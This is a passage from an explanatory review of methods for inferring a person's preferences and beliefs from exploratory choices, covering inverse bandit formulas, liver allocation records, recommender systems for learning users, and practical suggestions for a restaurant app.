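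Thompson sampling has no equally simple formula for more than two options. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use a similar rule, in which the probability of choosing option a is

p(a) = v((Q(a) − k) / u(a))

where u(a) is her uncertainty about the option, v is an S-shaped function such as Φ, and k is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reversing this rule and subtracting one option from another removes k:

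Q(r) − Q(a) = u(r) v⁻¹(p(r)) − u(a) v⁻¹(p(a))

Option r is the one she chose most often over the whole record. The formula gives her believed gaps exactly if she follows this rule exactly and the observer knows the exact probabilities. If she uses Thompson sampling instead, the formula is an approximation, and with two equally uncertain options and v = Φ, it overstates the gap by about 40 per cent.

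The larger problem is that the formula becomes very sensitive once she has nearly made up her mind. The table uses the two-option formula with a total uncertainty of 6 points.

| How often she chooses A | Inferred lead of A | Inferred lead if the observer's percentage is 1 point too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| 98% | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| 99% | 14.0 | infinite |

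When a person chooses A almost every time, her choices look nearly the same whether A leads by 14 points or 20. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only choices where she picked something other than her usual favourite, and only when both options had a reasonable chance of being chosen. In one of their main tests, each option needed a chance of at least 40 per cent. Fewer choices qualify as she settles on a favourite.

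The observer also has to know the probability of each choice, and a single choice reveals very little about it. In their simulations, the chooser made 20,000 choices and updated her beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000, so that the observer could count how often she chose each option between updates. Even with batches of 500, their formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that every estimated probability is within about 9 percentage points of the true one. Someone choosing restaurants would update their beliefs long before 500 dinners. An observer could instead assume that the chooser's probabilities change smoothly and combine information from neighbouring choices, but the answer would then depend on that assumption too.

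Even a perfect method would recover only what a person currently believes about her options, and that belief can be wrong. If one unlucky meal left the diner thinking that the new restaurant is 7 points worse than her usual one, but she still wavered between them, the method should recover that 7-point difference, even though the new restaurant is really better. That difference is the right number for predicting her next order, but an app meant to help her should also consider that her belief rests on one meal, and could suggest that she try the new restaurant again.

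### Following beliefs as they change

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) tried to recover both the true values and the changes in a decision-maker's beliefs over time. In a contextual bandit, the options differ each time and have known features, and the chooser learns how much each feature matters. A diner, for example, might learn how much she cares about spice, price and distance.

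One method assumes that the learner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. It fills in payoffs she could plausibly have seen, checks how well the resulting beliefs explain her choices, and revises its estimates until they settle. The other method assumes less about how she learns, only that her beliefs usually change gradually, but it recovers only those beliefs and not the true values.

They applied the second method to US records of who received donated livers between 1995 and 2020. Two blood measures, INR and creatinine, mattered little in 2000, became more important over the following years, less important towards the end of the decade, and more important again after 2015. These changes fit the history of a liver disease severity score that gives both measures a lot of weight, though the method had no information about that history. The score came into use in 2002, exceptions to it became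 more common over time, and a cap on exceptions followed in 2015.

The match is good evidence that the method can detect changes in how people choose, but much weaker evidence that it recovered their beliefs, because doctors who simply followed new allocation rules would have produced the same pattern. Hüyük and colleagues say they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions.

To test four methods against known beliefs, they simulated decision-makers using the features of real patients and organs. The table shows each method's average error in recovering those beliefs.

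| Simulated decision-maker | Assumes fixed preferences | Fits each tenth of the record separately | Assumes Bayesian learning | Assumes gradual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty bonus | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The Bayesian method did best for the two decision-makers who updated by Bayes' rule, and the flexible method did best for the one who did not. Each decision-maker had only five runs, and the fixed-preference method's errors varied a lot in the first two rows, so its disadvantage there is uncertain. The poor results in the second column are clearer. Dividing the record into ten parts allows for changing preferences, but leaves too few choices in each part to estimate them well.

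### Recommending to someone who explores

A recommender system can observe a person's choices and also decide which options the person gets to try. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the system recommends one option at a time and observes only whether the user accepts it. The user keeps a range of plausible values for each option. She rejects a recommendation only if its whole range lies below that of some other option, so she accepts anything that might still be the best.

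When a user is still learning, her rejections are more informative than her acceptances, but the early ones are unreliable because she has so little experience. The system therefore starts by recommending each option until she rejects it, then moves on to the next, which gives her experience while producing few rejections. Once she has accepted enough recommendations, the system treats her rejections as reliable and removes each option she rejects.

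In hard cases, a system that learns this way can need about ten times as many recommendations to reduce its risk of error from 10 to 1 per cent, assuming the user explores a typical amount. It would need only about twice as many if it could observe the payoffs.

In simulations with five options and a permitted error of 10 per cent, the system found the best option essentially every time, after an average of 737 recommendations. Recommending options equally often and picking the one with the most acceptances succeeded only 57 per cent of the time. Yao and colleagues also simulated users who accepted or rejected at random 10 per cent of the time. For these users, the system waited for several rejections before removing an option, and it succeeded 97 per cent of the time after about 905 recommendations. An option can be a whole category, such as Thai food, but at one dinner a day, 737 recommendations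 would still take two years.

In a second model, from *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the system offers the user two items and observes which one she takes. Trying an item also teaches her about similar items. If the system favours one kind of food early on, she remains a poor judge of the others and may turn down a dish she would have loved. The system then learns to stop offering it.

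The guarantee in this model doesn't require a particular exploration rule. The user's bonus for uncertain items may be positive, negative or different every time, within limits. The system's performance depends on how fast she learns. For a fast learner, multiplying the number of recommendations by 100 reduces the guaranteed upper limit on average loss about tenfold. For a slower learner, the limit may fall only threefold, and if her estimates never settle, it doesn't fall at all. The tests again used simulated users.

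Both systems give the user experience before relying on her choices. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of their task where the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. Robots trained to help a learner first tried the arms for her, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to like best. A robot trained on people who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

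### Do people meet these assumptions?

Most of these methods require knowledge of how a person explores. The evidence suggests that people use a mixture of rules, whose strength changes with the horizon. People also repeat choices out of habit, sometimes avoid the option they know least about, and differ widely. Measuring each person's rule first and then applying the right method would be hard, because individual differences were inconsistent when Witte and colleagues retested people on the Horizon Task.

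Random exploration makes preferences harder to recover even when the observer knows the learner's decision rule. Chan and colleagues measured how much five observed choices raised the probability density that a correct model of the learner gave to the true payoff rates. The density typically rose to about 2.6 times its initial value when simulated people followed win-stay-lose-shift or the Gittins index, but rose only 2 or 3 per cent when they used Thompson sampling or an uncertainty bonus with softmax noise. The last two rules most resemble human choices. Guo and colleagues leave choosers who randomise as an open problem and cite people as the reason it matters.

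An approximate model of how someone learns may still be enough to help them. Chan and colleagues trained a robot on people who choose the option with the best average but make 10 per cent of their choices at random. This robot also helped three other kinds of learner, though it hurt the Gittins player. The robot they trained on the Gittins player made most of the others worse off, so assuming that someone learns very well can be harmful.

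None of these studies compared the values it recovered from real people's choices with values known in advance. The liver records come from real decisions, but nobody knows what the decision-makers believed. Researchers could run the missing test on data from existing bandit experiments by using the method to estimate the payoffs from the choices alone, then comparing the estimates with the payoffs participants actually received.

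### What an observer can do now

An app can avoid some mistakes without solving the inverse problem. It can record how many times a customer has tried each option and which other options were on the screen. If she has ordered from a restaurant only once, the app should treat her opinion of it as unknown rather than infer a strong dislike. It can also ask how long she expects to stay in the city, to estimate her horizon roughly.

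Knowing the horizon helps the app weight each choice. If her noise is 12 points early in her stay and 6 near the end, one late choice between two similar restaurants gives the app about as much information as four early ones. When the restaurants differ by 8 points, one late choice gives about as much as three early ones. Late choices also reflect more experience and less of the information bonus, though curiosity may remain. Giving gradually less weight to earlier choices is probably better than dividing the record into separate periods, which worked badly in simulations by Hüyük and colleagues.

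To measure her noise, the app could create a known difference in value by randomly reducing the delivery fee at one of two restaurants that she knows equally well. The change in her orders would show how strongly she responds to a known amount of money, and the app could repeat the test as her departure approaches. This would express her preferences in money but still show only differences between restaurants. To recover absolute values, the observer needs a known value to measure from. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such case, in which the observer knows a way of choosing whose average reward is zero in every situation.

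The simplest remedy is to ask her how the meal was. The problem is hard because the payoff is missing from the data, and a rating supplies it. Yao and colleagues point out that few users give ratings, so the app should ask only when an answer would help most. One such time is after a first visit, when a new order might mean liking, curiosity or a test. Another is when she stops ordering from a place after one or two meals, because her later choices will provide no more information about it.

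The app can also ask what she is trying to do. A survey in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) asked users of a film site about their goals, with options that included finding films they were fairly sure to like and finding films they might not usually like but would enjoy trying. People can't always explain a particular choice, but most participants in the four-machine experiment by Daw and colleagues said they had sometimes tested the machines, even though the fitted model showed no sign of it. Before an order, the app could ask whether she wants a reliable dinner or something new, and count the order as evidence of what she already likes only if she wants a reliable dinner.
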